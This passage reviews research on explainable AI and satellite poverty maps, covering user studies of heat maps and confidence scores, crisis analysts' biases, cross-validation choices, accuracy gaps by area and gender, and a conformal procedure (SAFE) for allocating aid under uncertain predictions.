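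The tasks also differed in how easily people could check the model. Every factory worker had a reference picture of a faultless product. If the heat map marked a corner of a circuit board, the worker could compare that corner with the reference and see whether a part was missing. Having this reference probably explains much of the improvement, though the experiment did not test that. An X-ray cannot be checked this directly, and a satellite image is even harder to check. A heat map may direct the officer to a group of roofs, but no reference picture shows how wealthy their owners are.

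### Recognising a wrong prediction

Labarta, Kulicheva and colleagues (2024), in *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, tested whether people could use explanations to tell right predictions from wrong ones. In 2022 they showed 139 people photographs with the correct label of the object in each, but not the label an image classifier had chosen. The participants received either a heat map or the classifier's confidence scores, and judged whether the classifier had been right. Half of its predictions were wrong, so random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

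The experiment included Grad-CAM, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and LIME. LRP passes the output back through the network to the pixels, and LIME fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one image.

| What people received | Correct judgements | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | 70% | 75% | 64% |
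| Grad-CAM | 60% | 78% | 42% |
| LRP | 58% | 75% | 42% |
| SHAP | 56% | 34% | 78% |
| LIME | 55% | 59% | 50% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53% | 56% | 50% |

The figures for wrong predictions with Grad-CAM, LRP and LIME can be calculated from the other two columns, because right and wrong predictions were equally common. People with Grad-CAM maps mostly assumed that the classifier was right and caught fewer errors than they would have by tossing a coin, while people with SHAP maps mostly assumed that it was wrong. Both kinds of map therefore changed people's trust in the classifier more than they improved people's ability to tell when it was wrong.

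Plain confidence scores worked better than any of the heat maps. These scores are not true probabilities, but they let people compare the classifier's first choice with its second and third. The classifiers were AlexNet and VGG16, which were already old at the time, and confidence scores may be more or less informative for other networks. The task was also artificial because participants knew the correct label, whereas an officer does not know a village's true wealth. Spillner and colleagues cite a finding by Buçinca and colleagues that results on stand-in tasks did not predict results on real decisions.

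An explanation can also make people trust a bad model. Labarta and colleagues describe an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani with 41 participants and a model that used race and gender to make bail decisions. A deliberately misleading explanation listed acceptable reasons instead, such as earlier time in jail. People who received this explanation were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model as people who received none, although the model's decisions were the same. Checking the explanation against the model would have shown that it was unfaithful, but the participants had no way to do this.

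Honest explanations can lower people's trust in a model when they reveal a fault that people recognise. Labarta and colleagues describe another experiment, by Ribeiro and colleagues, in which people judged a deliberately biased model that told huskies from wolves. Significantly fewer people trusted the model after seeing an explanation that highlighted the bias. An officer could similarly use an explanation to notice that a network relies on a black strip in a satellite image.

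### Following bad advice

People often accept wrong advice even when they had the right answer beforehand. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, gave 108 people 20 questions each about meals for someone with diabetes. For every question, they answered alone, again after seeing an AI system's suggestion, and a third time with one of six kinds of additional support.

The AI system was wrong in 486 of the 2,160 cases. Participants had first answered 203 of these correctly, and they then switched to a wrong answer in 94 of the 203 (46%). When the AI system was right and the participant had first been wrong, the participant switched to the right answer in 200 of 481 cases (42%). Participants were therefore about as likely to give up a right answer after wrong advice as to correct a wrong answer after right advice. This may be partly because the questions the AI system got wrong were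 also the ones people felt least sure about.

Overall, the AI system's suggestions raised the share of correct answers from 65% to 68%. The system alone was right 77.5% of the time, so in this experiment, accepting all its suggestions would have led to better decisions than having a person check them.

Chen and colleagues found that accuracy rose significantly in the third round among people who saw confidence levels, but their stated trust in the system did not. This agrees with the result for confidence scores in the photograph experiment. The evidence is weaker, because each kind of support had only 18 participants and no comparison group reconsidered the question a third time without support. The paper is inconsistent about whether written or visual explanations improved accuracy.

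Neither experiment displayed a prediction interval with a known coverage, so neither shows how well officers would use one.

An explanation can't help people who don't read it. Spillner and colleagues asked participants to predict which university students would drop out, so that support could go to those who needed it. Participants made a first choice, saw a suggestion from a model that was right in 11 of 15 cases, and then made a final choice. In some of the explanations, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the participants who received it missed it.

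The researchers concede that they hid the instruction too well. It also appeared in the easiest case, where the model agreed with everyone's first choice and people had little reason to read further. Across all cases, people spent about 46% less time on their final decision when the model agreed with them. Errors that a person and a model share are therefore especially hard to catch. If an officer and a network both mistake a poor settlement for a comfortable one, the officer is unlikely to study the explanation closely.

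Among the 283 participants in the analysis, accuracy rose from 65.5% before the suggestion to 72.3% after it, about the same as the model alone. Final decisions made in less than two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took over 20 seconds, probably because people spent longer on difficult cases.

### Experiments with crisis analysts

A search found no randomised trial that gave aid workers a model's predictions with and without explanations. The closest project is *Scenario-based XAI for humanitarian aid forecasting*, which is about designing an explanation system for organisations that help displaced people. It discusses what planners need, such as information about causes and data quality, but does not test whether explanations improve their decisions.

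Researchers at Delft University of Technology have run related experiments on how people in crisis response treat flawed data. *On the Interplay of Data and Cognitive Bias in Crisis Information Management* (Paulus, Fathi and colleagues, 2022) describes a workshop with 24 participants, 21 of them experienced crisis analysts or decision-makers. Three teams had to decide where to place treatment centres during a fictional epidemic modelled on the 2014–2016 Ebola outbreak in West Africa.

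The researchers split the case counts so that each analyst was missing some of the numbers for the worst-hit district. In one country, that district had 310 cases in the full data, but one analyst's file contained only 5, fewer than for any other district. The analysts could find the true total by merging their files. All three teams noticed that their files differed, and one warned the others, but none fully corrected the counts. Each team used one member's incomplete file. They also failed to notice that most of them had no data on hospital beds.

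When decision-makers joined the teams, they asked whether the data was trustworthy, and the analysts told them about some of its limits. The discussion soon moved on to where the treatment centres should go. One decision-maker said, "Indecision kills." The researchers attribute this quick shift to time pressure and a wish for group harmony. That is plausible, but they had no comparison group with more time.

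Afterwards, participants could request more datasets. On average, they chose 2.9 that seemed likely to support their earlier decision and 1.8 that seemed likely to contradict it. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for information that agrees with what one already believes. The workshop suggests that in an aid programme, a warning about a prediction's limits may have little effect unless someone has the time and responsibility to act on it.

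A second study found no confirmation bias among crisis experts. Paulus, de Vries and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of cognitive bias on crisis decision-making*, ran online experiments with 460 members of the public, 50 government and non-profit workers and 21 crisis experts. Participants decided whether to help a company test a system that used AI and satellites to assess crises, then chose which articles about such technology to read. The experts chose slightly more articles opposing their decision than supporting it, but the difference was not significant.

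The two results may differ because the workshop participants had spent hours on their decision, while the online participants had just made theirs. Both samples were also small. The online study found no significant difference in confirmation bias between experts and the public, so it does not show that experience protects against this bias.

The crisis experts were also susceptible to anchoring, the tendency to estimate too close to a number seen beforehand. The researchers told participants either the smallest or the largest amount that the United Nations had given any country for its COVID-19 response, about US$60,000 or US$58 million, and asked them to estimate the average. Experts told the high figure estimated US$18.0 million on average, compared with US$11.4 million for those told the low one. A predicted wealth score could have a similar effect on an officer who sees it before considering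 other evidence, though the study did not test this.

*Bias and debiasing in data-driven crisis decision-making* (Paulus, 2023) reports an attempt to reduce confirmation bias. In an online experiment, 606 people, mostly with little or no experience of humanitarian work, chose whether a relief organisation should deliver food or shelter first. They then received one dataset that supported their choice but covered only some of the 100 districts, and another that opposed it and covered all of them. Participants rated the importance of recommendations based on each dataset.

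People showed about the same bias whether the supporting dataset covered 80 districts or only 20. A written warning about biased data made no significant difference. Filling in the ratings in advance did work. Recommendations from the incomplete dataset started at the lowest importance and those from the complete one at the highest, which shifted the balance between the two by about half a point on a five-point scale. Some of this effect may come from participants who left the ratings unchanged. An aid organisation would also need to know beforehand which source was more reliable to set the ratings correctly.

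## Tests of predictions against measurements that were held back

An officer who cannot judge a score from the image or a heat map has to rely on how accurate the model has been in other places. Researchers measure that accuracy by training the model on part of a survey and comparing its predictions with the part they held back. Pettersson and colleagues found R² values from 0.56 to 0.76 in eight recent papers on asset wealth. Those figures are hard to compare, partly because the tests differ in which places are held back.

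### Filling gaps, new areas and new countries

Suppose a country has 1,000 surveyed neighbourhoods. In a random split, researchers hide 200 of them from the model. Most of the 200 are close to neighbourhoods the model was trained on, so the test measures how well the model fills gaps between surveyed places. In a spatial hold-out, researchers hide every neighbourhood in a district or province to measure how well the model does in a new area. In a country hold-out, they hide a whole country. They usually repeat the test with a different part hidden each time until every place has been a test case. Statisticians call this cross-validation.

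When satellite images are split at random, the test can be easier than it appears because training and test images may overlap. If two neighbourhoods lie 1 km apart on an east–west street and each image is 6.72 km wide, the images share 85% of their area. A network that has memorised one image may do well on the other without having learned anything that helps in another province. Pettersson and colleagues therefore sorted neighbourhoods into five groups, with no overlap between images in different groups, then trained on three groups, calibrated on one and tested on the last.

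### Whether spatial hold-outs are too harsh

People who map forests, soils and species disagree about which test is fair. Those who favour spatial hold-outs point out that nearby places resemble each other, so it is too easy to predict a test place next to a training place. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) cites a study of forest biomass in central Africa in which R² ranged from 0.14 to 0.53, depending on the test. *Challenges in data-based geospatial modeling for environmental research and practice* (2023) cites a finding that random splits can give results up to 40% more optimistic than spatial ones.

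Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, argue that spatial hold-outs overstate a map's error. They treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon basin, 928 by 1,642 km, as the truth, so they could calculate a model's real error everywhere. They drew 500 training cells, estimated the error from those cells with each method, and repeated this 500 times. When the cells were spread evenly or at random, random splits gave nearly the right error and spatial hold-outs overstated it. When the cells were clustered, random splits understated the error, but spatial hold-outs still overstated it. A spatial hold-out tests a model only on places far from any training data, but many places on a real map have training data nearby. In a review that makes the case for hiding whole blocks, Roberts (2017) acknowledges that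 this can force a model to extrapolate and so overstate its errors at filling gaps.

*Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* (2023) replies that evaluating a model is a different task from evaluating a map. Wadoux and colleagues had complained that nobody had explained this difference clearly. A map's accuracy is its average error over one area at one time, but a ministry that wants to use the same model in an unsurveyed province needs to know the model's error in that province.

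Linnenbrink and colleagues propose matching the test to the task by choosing the held-out groups so that test places lie about as far from their nearest training places as places across the map do. In an extended version of the Amazon experiment, this method gave reliable estimates of accuracy for scattered, uneven and clustered training data. When the model had to predict an entirely new region, the method overestimated accuracy, as did random splits and spatial hold-outs. Rearranging old data cannot reproduce conditions that exist only in the new region. Both sides agree that only a fresh random sample from the area itself gives an unbiased estimate.

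A DHS survey comes close to such a sample, so splitting it at random is a reasonable way to test a map of the same country in the same year and to calibrate its prediction intervals. A random split is too easy a test for maps of districts that interviewers could not enter, of neighbouring countries and of later years, which are the cases where programmes most need a map.

### Accuracy within town and countryside

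Even a fairly measured national accuracy figure can mislead a programme that works only in villages. Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, tested predictions in Colombia, Honduras, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, Peru, the Philippines and the United States. They used ridge regression to predict each place's wealth from about 4,000 numbers computed from satellite images with fixed random filters. In each country, they held back a random quarter of the places for testing and repeated the test 100 times.

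They also simulated an aid programme for the poorest fifth of places. Its recall is the share of the truly poorest places that it selects, and its precision is the share of selected places that are truly among the poorest. The two are equal here because the programme selects as many places as there are in the poorest fifth. The table gives the range of country averages.

| Measure | Whole country | Urban places only | Rural places only |
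|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of predicted and measured wealth | 0.71–0.83 | 0.51–0.74 | 0.40–0.82 |
| Poorest fifth correctly selected | 54–71% | 46–65% | 38–73% |

Aiken and colleagues conclude that much of the accuracy at the national level comes from distinguishing urban from rural areas. The image features already separate the two before anyone trains a model to predict wealth.

R² drops partly because wealth varies less among villages than across the whole country. Suppose prediction errors have a standard deviation of 8 IWI points everywhere. If wealth has a standard deviation of 16 points nationally, R² is 1 − 64/256 = 0.75. If wealth has a standard deviation of only 10 points among villages, R² is 1 − 64/100 = 0.36, although the errors are no larger. The lower R² still matters for a rural programme, which has to tell those similar villages apart.

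In all ten countries, the model on average overestimated wealth in rural places and underestimated it in urban places, as would happen if its predictions shrank toward the mean. Its ranking errors varied by country. It ranked rural places too high in Colombia, India, Kenya, Mexico and Peru, and too low in Nigeria, the Philippines and the United States, with no clear error in Honduras and Indonesia.

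In eight countries, the simulated programme gave rural places a share of aid 1 to 5 percentage points smaller than survey data would have given them. In the Philippines and the United States, their share was 2 to 3 points too large. Poverty there is less concentrated in the countryside, and a model that has learned to associate built-up land with wealth misses poor urban districts. In Nigeria, the model ranked rural places too poor on average, yet they still received slightly too little aid, because only the ranking near the bottom affects who is selected. A programme should therefore check the results of its own selection rule instead of the average error.

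Aiken and colleagues tried two corrections. Mean calibration adds one constant to all urban predictions and another to all rural ones, so that each group has the right average. This often brought the allocation closer to the survey-based one, but it moved aid towards rural places everywhere, which made the error worse in the Philippines and the United States and created a new one in Mexico. Threshold calibration gives each group its own cut-off, set so that the group receives the share of aid it would have received in the training data. This removed the imbalance in all ten countries.

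Both repairs needed a reliable record of which places are urban. When the researchers predicted this from satellite images as well, the repairs mostly stopped working. Neither repair can improve the choice between two villages, because both, like linear calibration, leave the villages' predicted order unchanged.

### Finding the poorest quarter of Sri Lanka

Sri Lanka allows a stricter test because a census measured every place. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (Algama, Chandana and colleagues, 2026) predicted which of the country's 13,985 Grama Niladhari divisions, its smallest administrative units, were poorest on an asset index from the 2012 census. A random forest combined phone records from two operators, mapped data such as distance to roads, and 128 numbers per division that a deep network had computed from Landsat images.

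The random forest had a recall of 0.830 for a programme covering the poorest quarter of divisions. Choosing the divisions that were darkest at night had a recall of 0.450, and a lottery would give 0.25. Even with the random forest, about 600 of the 3,500 poorest divisions would go without aid.

These figures come from tests that hid whole groups of neighbouring divisions. With a random split, recall was 0.870, or 4.1 percentage points higher. That difference is small, perhaps because the hidden groups averaged only 42 divisions each and had surveyed areas just across the boundary. When the researchers hid whole provinces, recall was 0.944 in the Western Province but only 0.461 in the conflict-affected Northern Province. A team that knew only the national figure would have greatly overestimated the map's value in the north.

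The model also did worse in places unlike their surroundings. Algama and colleagues compared each division's wealth with the average of its eight nearest neighbours. The average error was 10.8% higher in the third of divisions that differed most from their neighbours than in the third that differed least. The relationship is weak (a rank correlation of 0.079), and the most different third includes rich enclaves as well as poor ones, so the result does not show how often the model misses a poor settlement in a better-off area. Adding features that compare a division with its neighbours made almost no difference.

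All these results may be somewhat too optimistic. The researchers cannot establish whether the network that computed the 128 image numbers was trained on the wealth labels of the hidden divisions. If it was, the random forest's inputs contained information about the right answers, even though the divisions were hidden from the forest itself. Preventing this would require retraining the image network for every split or using one that was never trained on wealth data.

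### When the measurement is itself a proxy

Algama and colleagues also checked how well their asset index stands in for consumption poverty. They compared it with official estimates for Sri Lanka's 331 divisional secretariats, each containing about 42 of the smaller divisions. The index identified 17 of the 25 poorest by consumption. A programme using the index would have missed the other 8 even if its model predicted the index perfectly. The true disagreement may be larger, because the official estimates come from a statistical model that uses the same census as the index.

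How well a model finds the areas that are poorest by consumption has to be checked directly against consumption data, because it can't be calculated by multiplying the model's error by the index's error. For example, a model might find 21 of the 25 areas that the index rates poorest, when those 25 include only 17 of the 25 poorest by consumption. If the four areas the model misses are all among the poorest by consumption and the four it picks instead are not, it finds 13 of the 25 poorest. In the opposite case, it finds 21. Algama and colleagues did not compare the model's predictions with consumption data.

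Most published accuracy figures are for predicting assets, which is easier than predicting income or consumption. *A review of machine learning and satellite imagery for poverty prediction* (Hall, Dompae and colleagues, 2023) found that studies predicting assets performed 17 percentage points better. Assets accumulate over years and often leave visible traces, such as a better house.

### Districts and countries the model has never seen

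In *High-resolution rural poverty mapping in Pakistan with ensemble deep learning*, Agyemang, Memon and colleagues (2023) used poverty scores for 1.67 million households to train networks to predict whether the typical household in each square kilometre of rural Sindh was chronically poor. Their results can be compared using the AUC, which is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen poor square as more likely to be poor than a randomly chosen square that is not. Guessing gives 0.5, and the measure can be compared across tests with different shares of poor squares. The AUC was 0.69 with a random split and between 0.62 and 0.70 in a more demanding test, in which the researchers held back whole districts.

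In 2022, Agyemang and colleagues commissioned a new survey of about 7,000 households in 174 squares of Ghotki, a district with no earlier scores. The model found 59% of the poor squares, compared with 50% for random guesses, a gain they consider significant. But only 44% of the squares it labelled poor were poor, compared with 45% for random guesses. The model therefore labelled about 60% of all squares poor, and picking 60% of the squares at random would also have found about 60% of the poor ones. On these figures, the model could not tell poor squares from others in Ghotki. The new district may not be the only cause of this poor result, because the training data were three to six years old by then and contained many wrong locations.

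Models have had mixed results in countries left out of their training data. When Yeh and colleagues held out whole African countries, predictions accounted for 70% of the variation in village wealth on average, and never less than 50%. They measured this with the squared correlation, which does not fall when predictions are too high by the same amount across a country. Zheng and colleagues also found a squared correlation above 0.65 in unseen countries but had trouble predicting the absolute level of wealth there. Such a model can help rank villages within a new country, but it is unsafe for deciding which of them fall below a fixed poverty line. A review by Tan and colleagues lists a study of poverty in Malawi, Tanzania and Uganda in which R² dropped from 0.72–0.78 to 0.40–0.54 outside the training countries.

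Crop yield models can fail in countries left out of their training data. Adjei (2026), in *Do Foundation Model Embeddings Improve Cross-Country Crop Yield Generalisation?*, predicted maize yields for 6,404 observations in Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, Rwanda and Tanzania. When the data were split at random into training and test sets, R² ranged from 0.17 to 0.30. When each country was held out in turn, all nine models had a negative R², meaning they were less accurate than guessing the average yield.

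Adjei's summary figures suggest that the best model may have learned little beyond recognising countries, which is useless in a country missing from its training data. Average yields ranged from 1,256 kg per hectare in Nigeria to 3,993 in Rwanda, and differences between the five countries' averages account for about 27% of the variation in yield. Predicting a field's yield from its country alone could therefore reach an R² of about 0.27, and the best model reached 0.30 with a random split. A large network pretrained on satellite images did not solve the problem, although Adjei gave it one image per season and it was designed for a series.

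### Later years

Old measurements go out of date much faster in some countries than in others. Zheng and colleagues used one census to predict village wealth in the next, about ten years later. The R² was 0.42 in Malawi and −0.71 in Mozambique. R² can be negative even if the ranking of villages has not changed. If every village gained 20 points, the old census would still rank them perfectly but would underestimate each one by 20 points.

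The satellite model Tempov predicted change in wealth with an R² of 0.69 in Malawi and 0.46 in Mozambique when it could train on full censuses from both years. With a full recent census but only 5% of the earlier one, R² fell to 0.31 and 0.29. Several competing models could predict wealth in a single year but did little better than chance at predicting change. A high score for one year therefore doesn't show that a map can identify which villages are getting poorer.

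Yeh and colleagues had found the same gap in 2020. Their models accounted for only 15% to 17% of the change in village wealth, and night-time light alone for less than 1%. Survey error is part of the difficulty. The average change was only 0.08 standard deviations of the wealth index. If each survey had a random error of 0.1, the difference between two surveys would have an error of √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14, which is larger than the average change. When the researchers built an index directly from changes in what households owned and averaged it over districts, the models accounted for up to half of the variation.

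### Households headed by women

Averages over whole villages can hide errors that affect some households more than others. In *Equitable AI*, Goodman, Nolan and colleagues (2025) used a 2014 survey of Ghana to calculate separate wealth averages for households headed by men and by women in each neighbourhood. They then trained a random forest on each set. R² was 0.85 for households headed by men and 0.75 for those headed by women.

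The survey had 8,008 households headed by men and 3,827 headed by women, so the averages for women were noisier. When the researchers randomly dropped households until each neighbourhood had equal numbers of both, the gap in accuracy shrank by about half, entirely because accuracy fell for the men. They could not determine what caused the rest of the gap. Interviewing more households headed by women would probably help, whereas changing the model's settings made little difference.

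The wealth index may also be more accurate for households headed by men than for those headed by women. Its weights come from all households, two-thirds of them headed by men, who more often own bicycles, radios and farmland. Goodman and colleagues recalculated the weights using only households headed by women. The standard index had put 25.3% of these households in a higher wealth fifth than the new one did. Testing predictions against the standard index would never reveal this problem, because the test treats the index as correct.

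### River forecasts as a contrast

Forecasts of river flow are much easier to check. In *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds*, a 2024 article in *Nature*, Grey Nearing and colleagues at Google trained a deep network on records from 5,680 river gauges and tested it at gauges they had withheld. In some tests, they withheld all the gauges in a continent or climate zone. At withheld gauges, the network's forecasts of extreme flows five days ahead were about as reliable as, or more reliable than, same-day estimates from the leading global flood-warning system.

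A river gauge measures flow every day, often for decades, so one withheld gauge can provide thousands of comparisons, including past floods, whereas a withheld village typically provides one average from about two dozen interviews. The gauge also measures almost exactly what the model predicts, rather than an index of it. However, public gauge records are scarcer in poorer countries, and a correct forecast of high flow does not show which streets will flood.

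### Checks that need no local measurements

An officer with no survey data for a district can still check how far the district is from the training data, measured by differences in the model's inputs rather than in kilometres. A large distance is one reason to doubt the prediction. Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend calculating how much each new place differs from the most similar training places, and trusting the accuracy figure only where this difference is no larger than it was during testing. They call the places that meet this condition the area of applicability. In their Amazon experiment, error estimates were closer to the true error when they excluded places outside this area.

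This check can catch a type of settlement or landscape that was missing from the training data, but not a change that the inputs do not record, such as a drought that ruins incomes but does not damage houses. With hundreds of learned features, the distance may also depend mostly on features unrelated to wealth.

Comparing two models is another easy check. If one predicts 15 IWI points for a village and the other predicts 35, at least one is wrong by 10 points or more, and the village is a good candidate for a visit. The comparison is more informative when the models use different data. In Sri Lanka, models based only on phone records or only on mapped satellite data each recovered about two-thirds of the 25 poorest divisional secretariats by the asset index, while a model with both, plus the image numbers, recovered 86%. The separate models evidently made different mistakes. Agreement between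 two models doesn't prove that either is right, because they can make the same mistakes, as the networks in an ensemble can.

Other methods try to estimate the accuracy itself. Reweighting assumes the model is equally accurate for similar places, wherever they are. If it classifies 90% of rural neighbourhoods and 70% of urban ones correctly, its estimated accuracy in a district where half the neighbourhoods are urban is 80%. A second method uses the model's confidence scores. Suppose the model classifies 80% of surveyed villages correctly, and 80% of all surveyed villages have a confidence score above 0.7. If only 65% of villages in a new district score above 0.7, the estimated accuracy there is 65%.

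These accuracy estimates can detect a shift towards the kinds of places where the model already performs poorly. Like weighted conformal prediction, they fail when the relationship between images and wealth has changed. If two districts have identical images but one has just lost its harvest, any method that uses only images and predictions must give both the same estimated accuracy. That estimate will be wrong for at least one district unless the model is equally accurate in both.

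### What a few dozen local measurements can settle

Visiting a small random sample of villages removes that blind spot but gives only rough estimates. The table shows the ranges in which a sample's results would fall about 95% of the time, assuming that errors have a standard deviation of 9 IWI points, the true squared correlation is 0.64, 30% of villages are poor, and the map misses 20% of those poor villages.

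| Villages surveyed | Uncertainty in the average error | Squared correlation observed | Share of poor villages missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±3.2 points | 0.38–0.81 | 0–44% |
| 100 | ±1.8 points | 0.51–0.74 | 6–34% |
| 400 | ±0.9 points | 0.58–0.69 | 13–27% |

Thirty villages are enough to show that a map overestimates a whole district's wealth by ten points, but far too few to measure exclusion errors, because only about nine of them will be poor. Even if the map classifies all nine correctly, it could still miss more than a quarter of the district's poor villages.

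The same sample allows a modest check on prediction intervals. If 90% intervals have their stated coverage, about three of the 30 true values should fall outside them, and the chance of seven or more doing so is below 3%. A team could therefore treat seven or more misses as a warning. But if the real coverage had dropped to 75%, this rule would detect the drop only about two times in three.

The choice of villages matters as much as the number. Villages near a paved road are cheaper to reach but probably richer and easier to predict. A team that visits only villages with predicted scores close to the poverty line learns about borderline cases but will miss very poor villages whose predicted scores are well above the line.

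Teams can also use local measurements to improve a model. Zheng and colleagues found that adding 5% of the labels from the target year quickly restored much of the accuracy that Tempov had lost over time. But villages used for retraining no longer provide an independent test. A team with measurements from 40 villages can instead retrain the model several times, leaving out a different small group of villages each time and testing on that group.

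### What a full survey can settle

With several hundred randomly chosen neighbourhoods, a team can measure exclusion errors with useful precision and compare regions, or urban and rural areas. Separate results for each group require more interviews. To estimate a 20% exclusion error to within 5 percentage points, a team needs about 250 poor neighbourhoods, or more than 800 neighbourhoods in all if 30% are poor. An equally precise estimate for each province requires the same number in every province.

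Even a survey this large contains errors. If wealth varies between households in a village with a standard deviation of 15 points, an average over 25 households has a standard error of 3 points, so even a perfect map would differ from the survey averages. Yeh and colleagues compared both survey averages and satellite predictions with censuses in eight countries. At district level, the survey averages agreed with the census only slightly better than the predictions did, so some of the measured prediction error comes from the survey.

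More interviews reduce that random error, but they do not correct an index that misidentifies who is poor. If a programme pays people according to consumption, the survey has to measure consumption in at least some of the villages, which takes longer than counting radios and rooms.

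## Simulations of aid decisions made with uncertain predictions

Most programmes can't afford a full survey, so they have to choose villages using predictions they know are partly wrong. Researchers can test rules for that choice on surveyed places, as in the ten-country simulation, and measure how many poor places each rule leaves out and how much aid the others receive. Pettersson and colleagues did this in August 2026 with their African poverty model.

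### What the intervals mean in household possessions

The model's R² of 0.75 was close to the best published result, but the median width of its calibrated 90% prediction intervals was 28.7 IWI points. An interval of this width centred on the average score runs from 18.1 to 46.8 and contains 39.7% of the surveyed neighbourhoods.

Global Data Lab's *Computing IWI* gives the number of points for each possession, so one can work out what such scores mean for a household. Many combinations give the same score, and these are three examples:

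| | Score of 18 | Score of 20 | Score of 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | Earth | Cement | Cement |
| Water | Unprotected well | Unprotected well | Borehole |
| Toilet | Pit latrine with slab | Pit latrine without slab | Pit latrine with slab |
| Sleeping rooms | One | One | One |
| Phone and a cheap item, such as a radio | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Electricity and television | No | No | Yes |

An officer could not tell whether typical households in a village with this interval have earth floors and no electricity, or cement floors and a television.

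With an R² of 0.75, the standard deviation of the errors is still half that of wealth. Halving it again would take an R² of about 0.94, and none of the eight earlier papers that Pettersson and colleagues compared got above 0.76. Pettersson and colleagues expect other models of similar accuracy to need similarly wide intervals. *Improving Estimates of Mean Welfare and Uncertainty in Developing Countries* (Merfeld, Newhouse and Dang, 2025) also found that wider intervals gave its machine-learning poverty estimates better coverage.

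Pettersson and colleagues also published a map of predicted wealth and interval widths across Africa for 2021. The intervals are wide in most of North Africa but narrow in Egypt. An officer should not treat the map's intervals as guaranteed, because the calibration neighbourhoods came from older surveys with shifted coordinates and may differ from the map's grid squares. The researchers call the mapped widths descriptive.

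### Sorting places into poor, not poor and undecided

A programme with a poverty line only needs to know which side of the line a village is on. It can classify a village when the whole prediction interval is on one side and otherwise leave it undecided. Ordinary conformal intervals are too cautious for this purpose because they are calibrated to contain the exact score. If the line is 20, a village with a true score of 60 and an interval from 40 to 55 counts as a miss, even though the score and the interval are both far above the line.

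Pettersson and colleagues therefore calibrate directly on errors that cross the line. With a limit of 5% for each kind of error, the method works as follows:

1. Shift the lower bounds until no more than 5% of the poor calibration neighbourhoods would be classified as above the line.
2. Take the calibration neighbourhoods that are not poor and that the first step has not already classified as above the line. Shift their upper bounds until no more than 5% of them would be classified as below it.
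3. Apply both shifts to each new neighbourhood. Classify it as above the line if its lower bound is above the line, as below if its upper bound is below the line, and otherwise as undecided.

Suppose the calibration set has 99 poor neighbourhoods, and the 95th smallest of their lower bounds is 17. The method can then raise every lower bound by 3 points. If a new village has a lower bound of 18, the shift raises it to 21 and the method classifies the village as above the line, whereas the unshifted interval would have left it undecided.

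The table shows the results for a line of 20 and a limit of 5% on each side.

| Method | Poor places wrongly put above the line | Other places wrongly put below it | Places classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point predictions | 20.1% | 13.3% | 100% |
| Intervals straight from the network | 2.7% | 0.4% | 46.5% |
| Ordinary conformal intervals | 0.9% | 0.0% | 34.0% |
| Separate corrections | 5.0% | 5.0% | 69.3% |

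Point predictions were less accurate for poor places than for others, as expected when predictions shrink toward a mean well above the poverty line. The new method classified twice as many places as ordinary conformal intervals did because it used all the error the programme allowed.

For every 1,000 neighbourhoods, point predictions put 157 on the wrong side of the line. The new method put 50 on the wrong side and left 307 undecided. If surveyors visited all 307 and classified them correctly, the programme would make 107 fewer errors than with point predictions, or about one fewer for every three neighbourhoods surveyed.

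### Withholding aid, giving it or sending surveyors

Pettersson and colleagues turned this method into a procedure for allocating aid, called SAFE (Screen And Follow up with Error control). An aid agency first decides what share of eligible neighbourhoods it is willing to leave out. It then withholds aid from neighbourhoods classified as above the line and gives aid to those classified as below it without surveying them. Surveyors visit the undecided neighbourhoods, and the agency gives aid to those they find eligible.

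The agency's limit determines how many places SAFE can screen out, but not how it should divide the rest between direct aid and surveys. Direct aid wastes some money on ineligible places, while surveys use money that could have gone to eligible ones. To choose this split, SAFE tries 101 settings for the upper bound, uses the calibration data to estimate how much aid each recipient would get under each, and picks the setting with the highest estimate.

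The simulations covered 17 countries with surveys completed after 2020 and used models trained only on data from other countries. The poorest quarter of neighbourhoods in each country were eligible for aid. Surveying a neighbourhood cost 100, and the total budget was 100 times the number of neighbourhoods, so surveying all of them would have left no money for aid.

The table compares the strategies at these prices for an invented country with 1,000 neighbourhoods, 250 of them eligible. Suppose the model can screen out 560 neighbourhoods, 10 of them eligible, which leaves 440. It classifies 140 of these as poor with fairly high confidence, and 120 of those are eligible. The other 300 include the remaining 120 eligible neighbourhoods. Every strategy leaves out 10 of the 250 eligible neighbourhoods, or 4%.

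| Strategy | Spent on surveys | Neighbourhoods receiving aid | Aid for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give to all except a random 4% | 0 | 960 | 104 |
| Survey all except a random 4% | 96,000 | 240 | 17 |
| Screen, then give to all 440 | 0 | 440 | 227 |
| Screen, then survey all 440 | 44,000 | 240 | 233 |
| Screen, give to 140 and survey 300 | 30,000 | 260 | 269 |
| Perfect knowledge | 0 | 240 | 417 |

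In the simulation, SAFE delivered more aid per eligible recipient, on average across the 17 countries, than giving to all, surveying all or using ordinary conformal intervals. This was true for exclusion limits from 0 to 30%. As the limit rose, SAFE came closer to the result with perfect knowledge, partly because leaving out more eligible places means sharing the money among fewer recipients.

### How far the result depends on its assumptions

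The price of a survey affects the results most. If a survey in the invented country cost 10 instead of 100, surveying all except a random 4% would leave 377 for each recipient. SAFE, which screens first and then surveys the other 440, would leave 398, or 6% more. When a survey costs 100, SAFE leaves 16 times as much as the random method.

Real prices vary widely. A DHS survey of 500 neighbourhoods costs about US$3,000 to 4,000 per neighbourhood, whereas a short questionnaire for 25 households might cost a few hundred dollars. The simulation also uses the same price for every neighbourhood, although it costs more to reach a remote village than one beside a main road. Surveyors using SAFE might have to visit scattered places, which would raise travel costs further.

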